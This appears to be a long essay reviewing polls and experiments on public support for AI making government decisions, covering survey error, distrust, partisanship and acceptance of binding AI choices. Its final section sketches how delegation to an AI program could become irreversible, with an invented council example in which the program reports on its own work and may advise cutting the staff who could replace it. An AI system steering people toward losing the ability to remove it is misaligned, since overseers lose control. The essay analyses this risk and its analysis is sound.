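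Even after weighting an opt-in online sample by sex and age, pollsters can't easily correct for the fact that everyone in it is comfortable answering questions on a website. This could matter much more in a survey about AI than in one about breakfast cereal.

The usual margin of error doesn't cover this problem. For a result near 50 per cent, the margin in percentage points is about 98 ÷ √n, where n is the sample size. A random sample of 300 people has a margin of nearly 6 points. IE University aimed for 300 people per country in 2019 but cited a margin of 3 points, which would be too small for a single country even if the sample had been random. When respondents are volunteers, no such formula can show how far the result is from the truth.

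Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Some people agree because they want to be helpful, and others because they have no opinion and "yes" is easier. Pollsters can detect this by asking people whether they agree with opposite statements. But all three AI questions in the Heartland poll proposed giving AI more power, so someone who supported every proposal would count as a supporter of AI rule three times. A question about banning AI from government would have shown that the same person supported that too.

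People may also give answers they don't mean. Some are joking or want to shock, and some use the question to complain about politicians. Others click at random to collect the reward. Random answers do the most damage when few people hold an opinion. Suppose that one person in ten answers yes or no by tossing a coin. Half of these people say yes, which adds 5 points, and the other 90 per cent of the sample answer honestly:

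measured support = 0.9 × real support + 5 points

When real support is 4 per cent, the error more than doubles the measured figure, to 8.6 per cent, but it does not change the figure when real support is 50 per cent. A surprising result about a rare opinion therefore needs better evidence than a result about a common one.

Answers from young and Hispanic respondents need particular care. In a 2022 experiment on an opt-in panel, Pew researchers asked Americans whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of those under 30 said they did, though hardly any American has one. The researchers found a similar problem among people who described themselves as Hispanic. Some respondents may lie about their age or background to qualify for more surveys, which would concentrate false answers in those groups. In the Heartland poll, voters under 30 and Hispanic voters were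 among the most enthusiastic about AI rule.

Some of the Heartland answers may also be unreliable. In the published breakdown, 13 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, or about 88 people, strongly approved of Trump's performance as president. A few may have changed their minds completely, but 88 is a lot. In the published questionnaire, Harris comes first among the candidates, "strongly approve" comes first among the opinions of Trump, and "strongly support" comes first in each question about AI. If people saw the answers in that order, anyone who always clicked the first one would appear as a Harris voter who strongly approved of Trump and strongly supported rule by AI.

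If all 88 had clicked "strongly support" without reading the question, removing them would lower support for AI control of policy from 41 to 37 per cent. Other careless respondents may have happened to click Trump's name and so gone undetected. If another 88 of them had also clicked "strongly support" without reading, removing them too would lower the figure to 33 per cent. Nobody knows how many respondents were careless, but these rough illustrations suggest that bad data could account for several points of the support and not for all of it.

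Half of voters without a high-school diploma strongly supported AI control of policy, compared with 13 per cent of voters whose highest qualification was a college degree. Only 86 voters in the survey had no diploma, so chance may explain part of the difference. A 2019 European survey by IE University found that graduates were at least as willing as other people to leave decisions to an AI. Either the relationship between education and support differs between Europe and the United States, or one of the surveys is misleading.

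Young Americans may also have become less enthusiastic since the Heartland poll. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) describes Gallup research in which the share of Generation Z respondents who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 per cent in a year. Gallup (2026) separately found signs that young adults were becoming more sceptical. Excitement about AI is not the same as support for AI rule, but it would be strange if support grew while excitement fell this much.

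### Reasonable estimates for each kind of question

A reasonable estimate is that 30 to 40 per cent of people who are online believe AI could make better decisions than elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's results have stayed near the top of that range, but it asks people whether they agree with a statement, and the tendency to agree with whatever is put to them has probably raised the results. A larger share, perhaps 50 to 60 per cent, trust a chatbot more than their representatives, and that share will change whenever people's opinion of politicians does.

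About a quarter of American adults would accept at least a small role for AI in decisions about governing. This is the most reliable estimate because Pew surveyed a random sample and asked a neutral question. The 2019 European figure is similar, but it is old and comes from an opt-in panel.

Between 30 and 40 per cent of American voters under 40 could plausibly support replacing most lawmakers with an advanced AI, provided the pollster first reminds them how unhappy people are with politicians. A neutral question would probably find less support. Among adults of all ages, support would most likely fall between 4 per cent, Pew's figure for support for giving AI a big role, and about 25 per cent. It could be higher if people believed that AI would keep improving.

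When people can choose a smaller role for AI, such as advising them or working alongside a human, only about 3 to 5 per cent choose to let it decide alone. The main surveys did not ask whether people would still want an AI in charge if they could never remove it, so there is no good estimate of how many would.

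## Whether distrust causes support for AI rule

Pollsters tend to attribute support for AI rule to distrust of politicians without testing that explanation. Quartz's *Could AI make better policy than politicians* reports that when IE University released its 2019 survey, Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind it, said the result "probably relates to" growing mistrust of governments and politicians. He may have been right, but a single question about AI can't show why people answered as they did.

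If distrust causes support for AI rule, greater trust in politicians would lead some supporters to change their minds. The cleanest test would be to randomly vary people's trust in politicians and then ask them about AI rule. In an experiment, Kelly randomly varied trust but asked about authoritarian government, so the evidence on AI rule is less direct.

### Discontent and AI in Germany

König's German survey looked most closely at who would let AI replace politicians. Respondents rated each use of AI on a five-point scale. König asked them to bear in mind that the technology would probably advance.

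König analysed support for replacing politicians with AI separately from support for more limited uses. Support for replacing them was very low, with only about 10 per cent of respondents (roughly 110 people) scoring at or above the midpoint of the scale.

König measured discontent in three ways. One question asked how satisfied people were with the way democracy works in Germany. Five more covered disaffection, such as feeling that politicians don't represent citizens. The last set asked about trust in parliament, the federal government, parties, the justice system and public administration. König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted, and compared five conceptions of it:

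| Conception of democracy | What its supporters want | Link with support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Competing views, and continuing chances to contest decisions | Negative, and the strongest of the five |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the people's one true will as directly as possible | Negative |
| Technocratic | Experts who use knowledge to find the best decision | None |
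| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who govern without bothering citizens | Positive |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Government that gives people whatever they currently prefer | Positive |

Many questionnaires on populism include anger at politicians. König left it out to measure it separately, so the negative result for populism means that people who want politics to follow the popular will tend to reject AI rule, whatever they think of politicians. The positive result for post-democracy fits poorly with the idea that distrust leads to support for AI rule. People who were happy to leave politics to politicians were more willing than others to see an AI replace those politicians. They may not mind much who governs as long as they don't have to take part.

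Of the three measures of discontent, only dissatisfaction with democracy predicted support for replacing politicians, and König describes the evidence as weak. König concludes that if politics loses more support, people are very unlikely to call for AI as a *deus ex machina* and might ask for more participation instead. That would fit the British and Dutch evidence that distrustful people want referendums.

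One result slightly strengthens the case for the distrust explanation. When König entered the measures of discontent one at a time, low trust in institutions predicted support for replacing politicians about as well as dissatisfaction did. It lost significance only when König included the other measures in the same model.

### What a regression can and cannot show

König's estimates come from regressions, which have roughly this form:

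support for AI = constant + *a* × distrust + *b* × optimism about AI + *c* × view of democracy + …

The number *a* is the expected gap in support between two people who differ by one point in distrust but match on everything else in the equation. This matching removes some misleading links. For example, if young people were both distrustful and keen on technology, distrust would seem to predict support for AI even if only age mattered. Including age in the equation removes that link.

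But matching can also remove a real effect. Suppose distrust leads people to stop valuing open debate, and this makes them content to be ruled by a machine. If we compare only people who value debate equally, the distrustful ones will be no keener on AI than the others, and *a* will be zero even though distrust increased support for AI rule. König's equation includes views of democracy, so it would miss such an effect. König had a good reason to include these views. Populists tend to trust institutions less and technocrats tend to trust them more, so leaving the views out could have produced a false link between distrust and support for AI rule.

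Nine in ten respondents scored below the midpoint on support for AI rule, so the regression mostly compares mild opponents with strong ones. The few who want AI rule could have quite different motives without much affecting the result. All of König's measures together explained 16 per cent of the variation in support for replacing politicians, compared with 41 per cent for AI in administration.

Germany may not be typical. König notes that it had the smallest share of technocratic citizens in Bertsou and Caramani's survey of nine countries, at 6.5 per cent. The link between technocratic attitudes and support for AI rule that König did not find in Germany might therefore appear in Greece, where the share was 19 per cent. König's respondents also answered before the release of ChatGPT, when few of them could have asked an AI about a policy question such as the budget.

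Finally, a regression can't show which attitude came first. König argues that people form their general political outlook over many years, whereas their opinions about AI in government are recent, so the outlook is more likely to shape the opinions than the reverse. This is plausible for someone's idea of democracy but less convincing for trust in institutions, which news about AI can change.

### Trust in government and AI in the civil service

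When AI would have less authority, people who trust government more tend to support its use more. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan. Respondents rated the use of AI for simple and complex administrative tasks from 1 to 5, and their trust in government from 1 to 7. The table gives the study's regression estimates of how much higher support was among people with the most trust than among those with the least. The first column adjusts for age, education, ideology and similar differences. The second also adjusts for fear of AI, belief in its benefits and confidence in using it.

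| Country and task | Difference in support | Difference after allowing for views of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, simple tasks | 0.80 points | 0.38 points |
| Britain, complex tasks | 0.58 points | 0.24 points (not significant) |
| Japan, simple tasks | 0.46 points | 0.28 points |
| Japan, complex tasks | 0.52 points | 0.37 points |

Pickering and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government give its new projects the benefit of the doubt, while people who don't may regard AI as another scheme by unaccountable officials. Trust appears less important in the second column than in the first. Much of the link between trust and support in Britain exists because people who trust the government also think better of AI, and belief in AI's benefits predicted support far more strongly than trust did.

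The government runs the AI that processes tax returns, so someone who distrusts the government has reason to distrust that AI too, but an AI that replaced ministers would remove the people they distrust. Distrust could therefore reduce support for AI in roles with little authority and increase support for AI in roles with the most. König's data fit this idea only loosely, since discontent was weakly linked to support for AI in the roles with the most authority and not linked to support for it in lesser roles. Still, a government that wins support for its chatbots does not necessarily build support for AI rule, because the two may appeal to different people.

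### An experiment on the chair of the Federal Reserve

Researchers can't easily assign people a level of trust in politicians, but they can change which side a powerful official seems to be on. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) did this in *Ad Machina* with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, first appointed Powell chair, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell people that either party's president had chosen him.

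In the summer of 2024, about 2,500 Americans answered a survey about whether they would support an AI setting the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. People who read that a president from the other party had appointed Fed chair Jerome Powell were more supportive than people who read that their own party's president had. Chance determined which message people read, so the two groups should have been alike in age, general distrust and optimism about technology. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of a cause than König's regressions.

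The message won't have changed everyone's mind about Powell. Some people would have ignored it, and others already had a firm view. The researchers therefore estimated a complier average causal effect, or CACE. Compliers, in this experiment, are people whose belief about Powell's side depends on which message they read. The calculation is:

CACE = difference in support between the groups ÷ share of people whose belief the message changed

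The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Read that own party appointed Powell | Read that other party appointed Powell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Powell is on the other side | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Average support for the AI, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 points |

The message changed the beliefs of 40 per cent of people (the compliers). If it had no effect on the other 60 per cent, the whole 0.2-point difference in average support came from the compliers, so their support rose by an average of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 points.

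The method fails if the message affects support for AI rule in any way other than by making people see Powell as an opponent. Trump's name alone might irritate a Democrat into preferring a machine, even if that person still thinks of Powell as neutral. If half of the 0.2 points came from such irritation, the effect of seeing Powell as an opponent would be only 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 points. Compliers may also be unusual. Casini, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of estimate can differ from the average effect in the wider population, and here it leaves out everyone who already had a fixed opinion of Powell.

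### The size of the effect

The abstract of *Ad Machina* gives the complier average causal effect (CACE) as "over 45%" but does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 20 per cent of compliers had supported the AI at first, a relative increase of 45 per cent would bring support to 29 per cent, while a rise of 45 percentage points would bring it to 65 per cent. A rise of 45 percentage points would be a very surprising effect for one sentence about a central banker.

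A third reading, that the 45 per cent is a share of a standard deviation, is more likely. In a conference abstract for the same experiment, DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern describe an increase of 35 per cent of a standard deviation. If the 45 per cent is measured the same way, it isn't a change in the number of supporters. It would move a person from the exact middle of public opinion to a position more favourable than about two thirds of the public. On a five-point scale with answers as widely spread as those of Pickering's British respondents on complex tasks, the increase would be a little under 0.6 points. That is a substantial effect for a survey experiment, but it wouldn't turn a firm opponent of AI into a supporter.

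The comparison also doesn't show which message changed people's views. Hearing that an opponent was in charge of interest rates may have made people more supportive of an AI, or hearing that an ally was in charge may have made them less supportive. In the second case, people would simply be protecting an official they liked.

Interest rates are also a favourable subject for AI, because setting them is a technical decision made by someone voters don't elect. Unlike replacing Congress, replacing Powell with a machine would not take away anyone's vote.

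### Partisanship outside the experiment

Americans did judge the Federal Reserve by party in ordinary life. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, found that people from the president's party trusted the Fed most in every year from 2001 to 2023. But in 2025 Republicans still trusted it less than Democrats did, even after Trump returned to office. They may have come to see Powell himself as an opponent, whoever was president.

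The effect also appears outside central banking. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025) found in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* that liberals were more willing to accept AI policy advisers when the existing policy was conservative, and conservatives when it was liberal. People didn't seem to become more accepting of other kinds of policy adviser in the same way, so they weren't just welcoming anyone who might disrupt a policy they disliked.

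Both groups also thought AI was more impartial when the existing policy leaned against them. Cornil and colleagues found signs that people who would gain from a change find reasons to call AI neutral. This is the reverse of the supposed order, in which people first believe AI is impartial and then want it to govern.

AI could easily lose this advantage. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had first warned people that the chatbot was biased against their party. These people were only getting information from it, and they would have more to fear from a biased AI that set interest rates. Once people think an AI favors a party, half the country may dislike it for the same reason they disliked Powell.

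### How thinking about AI changes views of people

Opinions of AI can also affect opinions of human rulers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. The researchers asked people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with human recruiters and once with an AI doing the hiring. They randomized the order of the two questions.

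Comparing the AI with human recruiters made people view the AI more favorably, whichever they considered first. People who considered the AI first were more worried about human recruiters than people who started with the humans. Those who considered the humans first were less worried about the AI than those who started with it. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, suggests that once AI is a conceivable alternative, people start to notice the shortcomings of human decision-makers.

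This could create a link between distrust and support for AI even if people had no long-standing distrust. A person who is fairly content with the local council might read about an AI mayor, start thinking about the councillors' favouritism, and then tell a pollster that they distrust the council and like the AI. The order of questions in a survey could have the same effect. The Heartland poll reminded people of their dissatisfaction with politicians just before it asked about AI, and the Exeter-led experiment offers some evidence that such reminders make AI look safer.

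Hiring differs greatly from lawmaking, however, and the researchers measured worry about discrimination rather than willingness to hand over power. Someone can worry about human bias without acting on it, and can choose a machine for other reasons. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to redistribute money, a task with no objectively correct answer, but concern about human bias did not explain their choice.

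### Acceptance of AI in less democratic countries

People in less democratic countries are, on average, more positive about AI, which might seem to support the distrust explanation. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared 47 countries, using a survey of 48,340 adults from late 2024 and early 2025 and a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10. After they allowed for differences in age, education, income and knowledge of AI, countries five points higher on the index scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of attitudes to AI. The link remained statistically significant for acceptance of AI and for belief that it is trustworthy, but not for trust in AI.

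The pattern remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so it doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. It also remained when they used democracy scores from 2017, which makes it unlikely that AI produced the whole pattern by weakening democracy. Even so, the researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect, because with only 47 countries they could control for just a few of the many ways in which countries differ.

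People were accepting AI in general, not AI rule. A pattern among countries also may not hold among the people within them. Citizens of less democratic countries don't necessarily distrust their governments. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which people in "flawed" democracies were more positive about AI than people in full ones and also trusted government bodies more. One possible explanation is that people who are used to decisions they can't question mind less when a machine makes them. If so, habit could lead people to accept AI rule even if they aren't angry at politicians.

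### Distrust that AI itself causes

Fear of AI can also make people lose faith in democracy. Research by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs (2026), as described by the University of Vienna, began with survey data on more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in politics.

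They then ran experiments in the United States and Britain, the second with 1,202 people, according to Labroots (2026). Some participants read that AI would replace human workers, and others read that it would create new jobs. The first group expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI. The researchers didn't test why, but perhaps people blamed politicians for failing to protect them.

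These results are evidence against the assumption that distrust always comes before opinions about AI. They may also explain why the overall link between distrust and support for AI rule is so weak. People who lose trust because they fear for their jobs are unlikely to want an AI in government. If other people turn to AI because they are tired of politicians, the two groups would partly cancel out in a survey. König's regressions control for optimism about AI, which should remove some of this effect. In Pickering's British data, controlling for views of AI cut the link between trust and support by more than half, as we would expect if fear of AI caused some of the distrust.

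### A particular ruler or politicians in general

There is better evidence that people support AI rule because they dislike a particular ruler than because they distrust politicians in general. When DiGiuseppe and colleagues varied only the apparent loyalties of one official, support for AI changed. König measured discontent with politics in several ways and found little connection with support for AI. The two explanations overlap, since someone who regards every party as an opponent is always in the position of a Democrat reading about Trump's appointee. But if many people saw politics this way, König should have found a stronger connection.

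The comparison isn't quite fair, because DiGiuseppe's experiment and König's survey differ in country as well as method. American voters usually see one of two parties in power, while German governments are coalitions, and many Germans may dislike only part of their government. König's analysis didn't include whether a respondent's own party was in office, so it could have missed a partisan effect. An experiment like DiGiuseppe's in Germany, or a survey like König's in the United States, would help separate the effect of country from that of method.

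Some American evidence also counts against the idea that distrust causes support for AI rule. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that average support for developing AI became higher among Republicans than among Democrats in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. A year later, the Heartland poll found more support for AI control of policy among Trump's admirers than among his critics. If people supported AI rule because they disliked their current ruler, his critics should have supported it more.

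Careless answers may explain part of the Heartland result. People may also be considering who would control the AI. The Federal Reserve question gave respondents a way to take a decision away from an opponent. Support for developing AI, by contrast, may depend on which party people expect to direct it, and a Republican in 2025 could expect a Republican government to do so. If so, people in both cases favor AI when it seems likely to move power towards their own side.

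Support of this kind would shift from one party's voters to the other's as elections changed which party held power. If Democrats supported an AI central banker more under a Republican chair and less under a Democratic one, while Republicans did the opposite, a national poll could show the same percentage every year even though the supporters were different people. Few of them would have a reason to make the arrangement permanent, since each party would want to take the decision back once it won.

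## What people accept when an AI's decisions are binding

People can tell a pollster that an AI could govern well without having to obey it. If its decisions were binding, they would have to accept even those that went against them. Governments have given AI systems little authority to make binding decisions, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and experiments that make the idea more concrete.

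### Believing that an AI is better and wanting it to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project's ninth Global Dialogue, a 2026 survey, recruited 1,103 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was young, urban and used to being online. Although 36.6 per cent thought AI could decide better than their representatives, only 3.7 per cent wanted it to decide for their community, and 8.4 per cent wanted a human to do so. By far the most popular of the published answers, at 49.7 per cent, was an AI that explains the issues while people decide for themselves.

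The figures of 36.6 and 3.7 per cent are compatible because the questions offered different alternatives. The first compared AI with representatives, so a low opinion of politicians was enough reason to agree. The second let people keep the decision for themselves. Similarly, a patient can think one surgeon is better than another and still want to decide whether to have the operation.

Few people were defending politicians, because few wanted any human to decide for them. They may have been thinking of decisions that residents can realistically take part in, such as those about a local park or a bus route. Nobody can study every line of a national budget, so more than 3.7 per cent might choose an AI for decisions that someone has to make on people's behalf.

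Other answers suggest that accuracy isn't the main obstacle. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent of respondents still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely shared reason was that humans have to live with the decision and the AI does not, an objection that would still apply to a more capable model.

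However, about a third of people did not rule out letting an AI make the rules, far more than the 3.7 per cent who wanted one to decide for their community. Some of that third might accept an AI lawmaker in the right circumstances. Convenience also seems to matter, since a third of respondents would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than sit through a longer meeting in person. An AI that applies rules has less authority than one that writes them, but it still makes a decision.

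People were also more willing to let an AI generate their arguments (about 31 per cent) or represent them (27 per cent) than to send it to a meeting in their place (9.5 per cent). The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that these attitudes will change and warns that handing decisions to AI could become the default.

### Choosing who divides the money

In an experiment with real money, most participants chose to let a machine decide. For *Ruled by robots*, Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan recruited 212 people, nearly all of them students. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then paired them and told them what each had earned.

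Each participant chose either an unknown person or an algorithm to decide whether to redistribute the tokens. The person's only instruction was to make a fair decision. If the two members of a pair disagreed, one of their choices was selected at random. The person's or algorithm's decision was binding, and the researchers paid participants according to the result of one randomly chosen round.

The algorithm imitated the judgements of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by counting zeros and the other had earned none, about 76 per cent of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 per cent.

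To test whether people chose the algorithm because they feared bias, the researchers had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings. In one version of the experiment, the human decider knew which participants shared their taste, which can be enough to make people favour their own group. In the other, the researchers kept the choices secret. Participants chose the algorithm 63.9 per cent of the time when bias was possible and 63.3 per cent when it wasn't.

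Most participants preferred the machine even though the decision was binding, which is the opposite of the Global Dialogue's result. Participants couldn't choose to decide for themselves, which explains part of the difference but not all of it. Among people in the Global Dialogue who wanted someone else to decide for their community, more than twice as many chose a human as chose an AI.

The kind of human decider probably mattered too. In the experiment, this was an anonymous stranger whom nobody had elected or could question. The algorithm reflected the views of several hundred people, so choosing it was a little like trusting an opinion poll over a single judge.

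Once participants saw the results, they rated the human's decisions slightly fairer than the AI's, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and were more satisfied with them by a similar margin. Getting the decider they had asked for did not make them any happier with the decision.

Chugunova and Luhan suggest that a more consistent algorithm would do better. Their algorithm mixed principles of fairness in 13 per cent of its decisions, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones, and participants strongly disliked such decisions whoever made them. But the quarter-point difference already accounts for this, so a consistent algorithm would still be at a small disadvantage. People seem to care much more about what they get than about who decides, since losing tokens lowered fairness ratings by 0.9 points.

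Participants took home an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes. An unfair decision cost them a few euros and affected nothing outside the experiment, which they could quit by closing a browser window. A tax law takes money every year, and people can't simply opt out. The algorithm also only divided tokens between two people, while a government decides which problems to tackle and whom to tax. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would accept government by AI, though it shows that many will let a machine settle a question of fairness.

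### AI alone and AI with human approval

People seem less willing to accept a machine making government decisions. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) built on an experiment that Marco Lünich and Christopher Starke ran in 2019. In the earlier study, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Some read that politicians make the decision, some that an AI system makes it alone, and some that an AI makes suggestions for politicians to approve. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the budget.

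The table shows how the two arrangements with AI scored compared with politicians deciding alone. People answered on five-point scales.

| What people rated | AI suggests, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to have a say | 0.26 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | 0.35 points lower |
| Whether the decision would achieve its goals | No clear difference | 0.22 points lower |
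| Whether they accepted the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 points lower |

People were less willing to accept the same budget when an AI had decided it alone. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the text even said the system used all available data to produce the best result. The case for AI rule depends on people judging a government by its results, but here they judged the result partly by who had produced it.

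People's poor opinion of the existing system did not help the AI either. They rated politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for giving citizens a say, and the AI still did worse. The participants were well-educated volunteers with nothing to lose, and they answered before ChatGPT existed, so the size of the gap may be different today.

The later study asked 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. It compared having an AI propose sites with having a citizens' council propose them. A public authority made the final decision in both cases, so the AI never decided alone. People rated the AI-assisted process 0.23 points lower for citizens' chance to have a say, but the ratings did not clearly differ on the other measures. That difference may have little to do with AI, because a citizens' council visibly gives people a role that ordinary planning does not.

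Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a national emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. Half the participants read a statement in which Germany's economy minister described energy as a weapon. The statement made no detectable difference, but Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, so many of the other participants probably already saw energy as a security matter.

When politicians had the final say over the EU budget, most of the disadvantage of using AI disappeared. In the later study, people rated the AI-assisted choice of wind turbine sites as highly as the citizens' council on most measures, even though a survey that the researchers cite found that only about 15 per cent of Germans favour using AI in political decisions. Human approval may also explain this result, but the study had no version in which the AI decided alone, so it can't confirm that. Human approval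 may reassure people more than it should, since an authority that approves every site the AI proposes has the final say only formally.

### Better service and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, looked directly at whether people feel in control. They had 1,198 people in Britain read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some, human officials did the work, and in others an AI did routine tasks more efficiently.

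Reading about the efficient AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also increased people's sense of losing control over important decisions by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Other descriptions included the same benefits and added one drawback. The state might come to depend on the AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might understand how it reached them. Each drawback lowered trust below its level among people who read about human officials. Of those who read about dependence, 82 per cent felt a lack of control, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

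Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve and trust rises, so the government introduces more. People notice only later that they can't challenge the system or manage without it, and they then lose trust in the government as well as the AI. The experiment supports part of this account by showing how people react when someone points out the drawbacks. It doesn't show that people would notice them unprompted, or that their reaction would last.

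### Getting used to an algorithm in charge

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that tested whether people accept AI in government once they get used to it. More than 1,500 American workers did paid tasks on an online job site. Some were told that a human manager had decided whether they would get a better-paid task, and others that an algorithm had. In reality, the researchers assigned the decisions at random.

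Workers whose boss was an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort than those whose boss was human. But in what looked like an unrelated survey a few days later, the two groups did not differ in their views on using AI for public decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps. This was true whether the algorithm had given workers the better-paid task or turned them down.

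Familiarity therefore didn't make people more willing to accept AI in government, and a bad experience didn't make them less willing. If people don't connect how an algorithm treats them with who should govern, resentment may be slow to turn into pressure for change. But one short job is a mild test, and years of dealing with an AI tax office could have a stronger effect.

Information changed more minds than experience did. For the task, some workers read expert comments about AI, while others read expert comments about fashion. Comments about the benefits of AI increased support for its use in public policy, even among sceptics, and comments about its risks reduced support. The changes were modest, and views on granting parole hardly moved. As in the Global Dialogue, people seem especially reluctant to let a machine decide about someone's freedom.

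### The people who live with the decisions

A majority can approve of an AI whose decisions mostly affect other people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied this possibility in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They compared welfare claimants with non-claimants in a sample of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

In the first of three surveys, Americans imagined that public servants took eight weeks to decide on a claim. An AI could decide one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject more people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

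That average hid a gap of about 6 points between the two groups, with claimants less favourable to the AI than other people. The gap was almost the same in a British survey about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Claimants have more to lose from a wrongful rejection but also more to gain from a quick decision, so having more at stake doesn't fully explain their caution.

The British survey also included an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants. The average answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the scale. So an AI would have to perform somewhat better than public servants before people were indifferent between the two.

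A right of appeal had little effect. Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that claimants could ask for redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. These participants understood that claimants could appeal, yet they were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide. They may have doubted that an appeal would succeed, or worried about paying the rent while they waited for the result.

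People who didn't claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in the American survey and 4 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn extra money by guessing accurately. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly. The two groups did not hold opposite views, and the overestimates are small. But they suggest that voters could support an AI authority partly because they wrongly believe that the people under it don't mind.

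Amsterdam's experience shows how such a system can fail. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes Smart Check, a program the city piloted to find welfare fraud. It gave each application a risk score based on the applicant's address, family, income and earlier claims, and staff investigated the ones with high scores. The program disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to object. The city suspended it in 2025 after criticism from campaigners, lawyers and researchers.

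The city was able to stop using Smart Check because it had given the system very little control. The system was a pilot, and officials still investigated the cases, so they could continue without it.

### How delegation can become irrevocable

A law that lets parliament dismiss an AI makes the delegation revocable in practice only if somebody else can do the AI's job.

Wuttke and colleagues explain the problem with principal-agent theory, which deals with how someone who delegates a task (the principal) keeps control of whoever carries it out (the agent). Principals usually want an agent who knows more than they do, but such an agent is harder to supervise. When the agent is an AI system, a government may also lose the staff who used to do the work, spend heavily on the new system and come to rely on the company that supplies it. Each of these makes the delegation harder to reverse.

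In this invented example, a city council uses a program to prepare its annual budget. Without the program, the work would take one officer 60 months, or 20 officers three months. The law requires a new budget every 12 months. Two officers retire each year, and the council saves money by not replacing them.

| Years since the program took over | Officers who can still prepare a budget | Months they would need without the program |
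|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 |

After seven years, the council can still dismiss the program and produce a budget on time, but after eight it can't, because two more people have retired. The council never voted to make the program permanent and still has the legal right to dismiss it.

The council could hire experienced officers from elsewhere, but not if neighbouring councils have made the same savings. It may also struggle to tell when to take the job back. If the program produces the city's financial figures, councillors will judge its work by its own reports. This is a version of Danaher's concern that officials may keep the power to overrule a system without knowing when to use it.

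A careful council could avoid this by keeping a few more officers and having them prepare a budget by hand every other year, much as a hospital tests its emergency generator. That would cost money every year and bring no visible benefit unless something went wrong, so the council would be tempted to cut it, perhaps on the program's advice.

Delegation can also become irrevocable through a series of small rule changes. A council might first let the program draft the budget, then let the draft take effect unless councillors object within a month, and later require a two-thirds majority for an objection. A simple majority could reverse the early changes, but after the last one, a minority could keep the program even if most councillors wanted to remove it. If the council also let the program decide which objections were valid, even a two-thirds majority might not be enough.

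Every step in both examples could happen without anyone wanting an AI that humans can't remove. A resident might support every step for good reasons, such as lower costs or faster decisions, and be dismayed by the outcome, which they would not have knowingly supported.

### Why surveys rarely ask about taking power back

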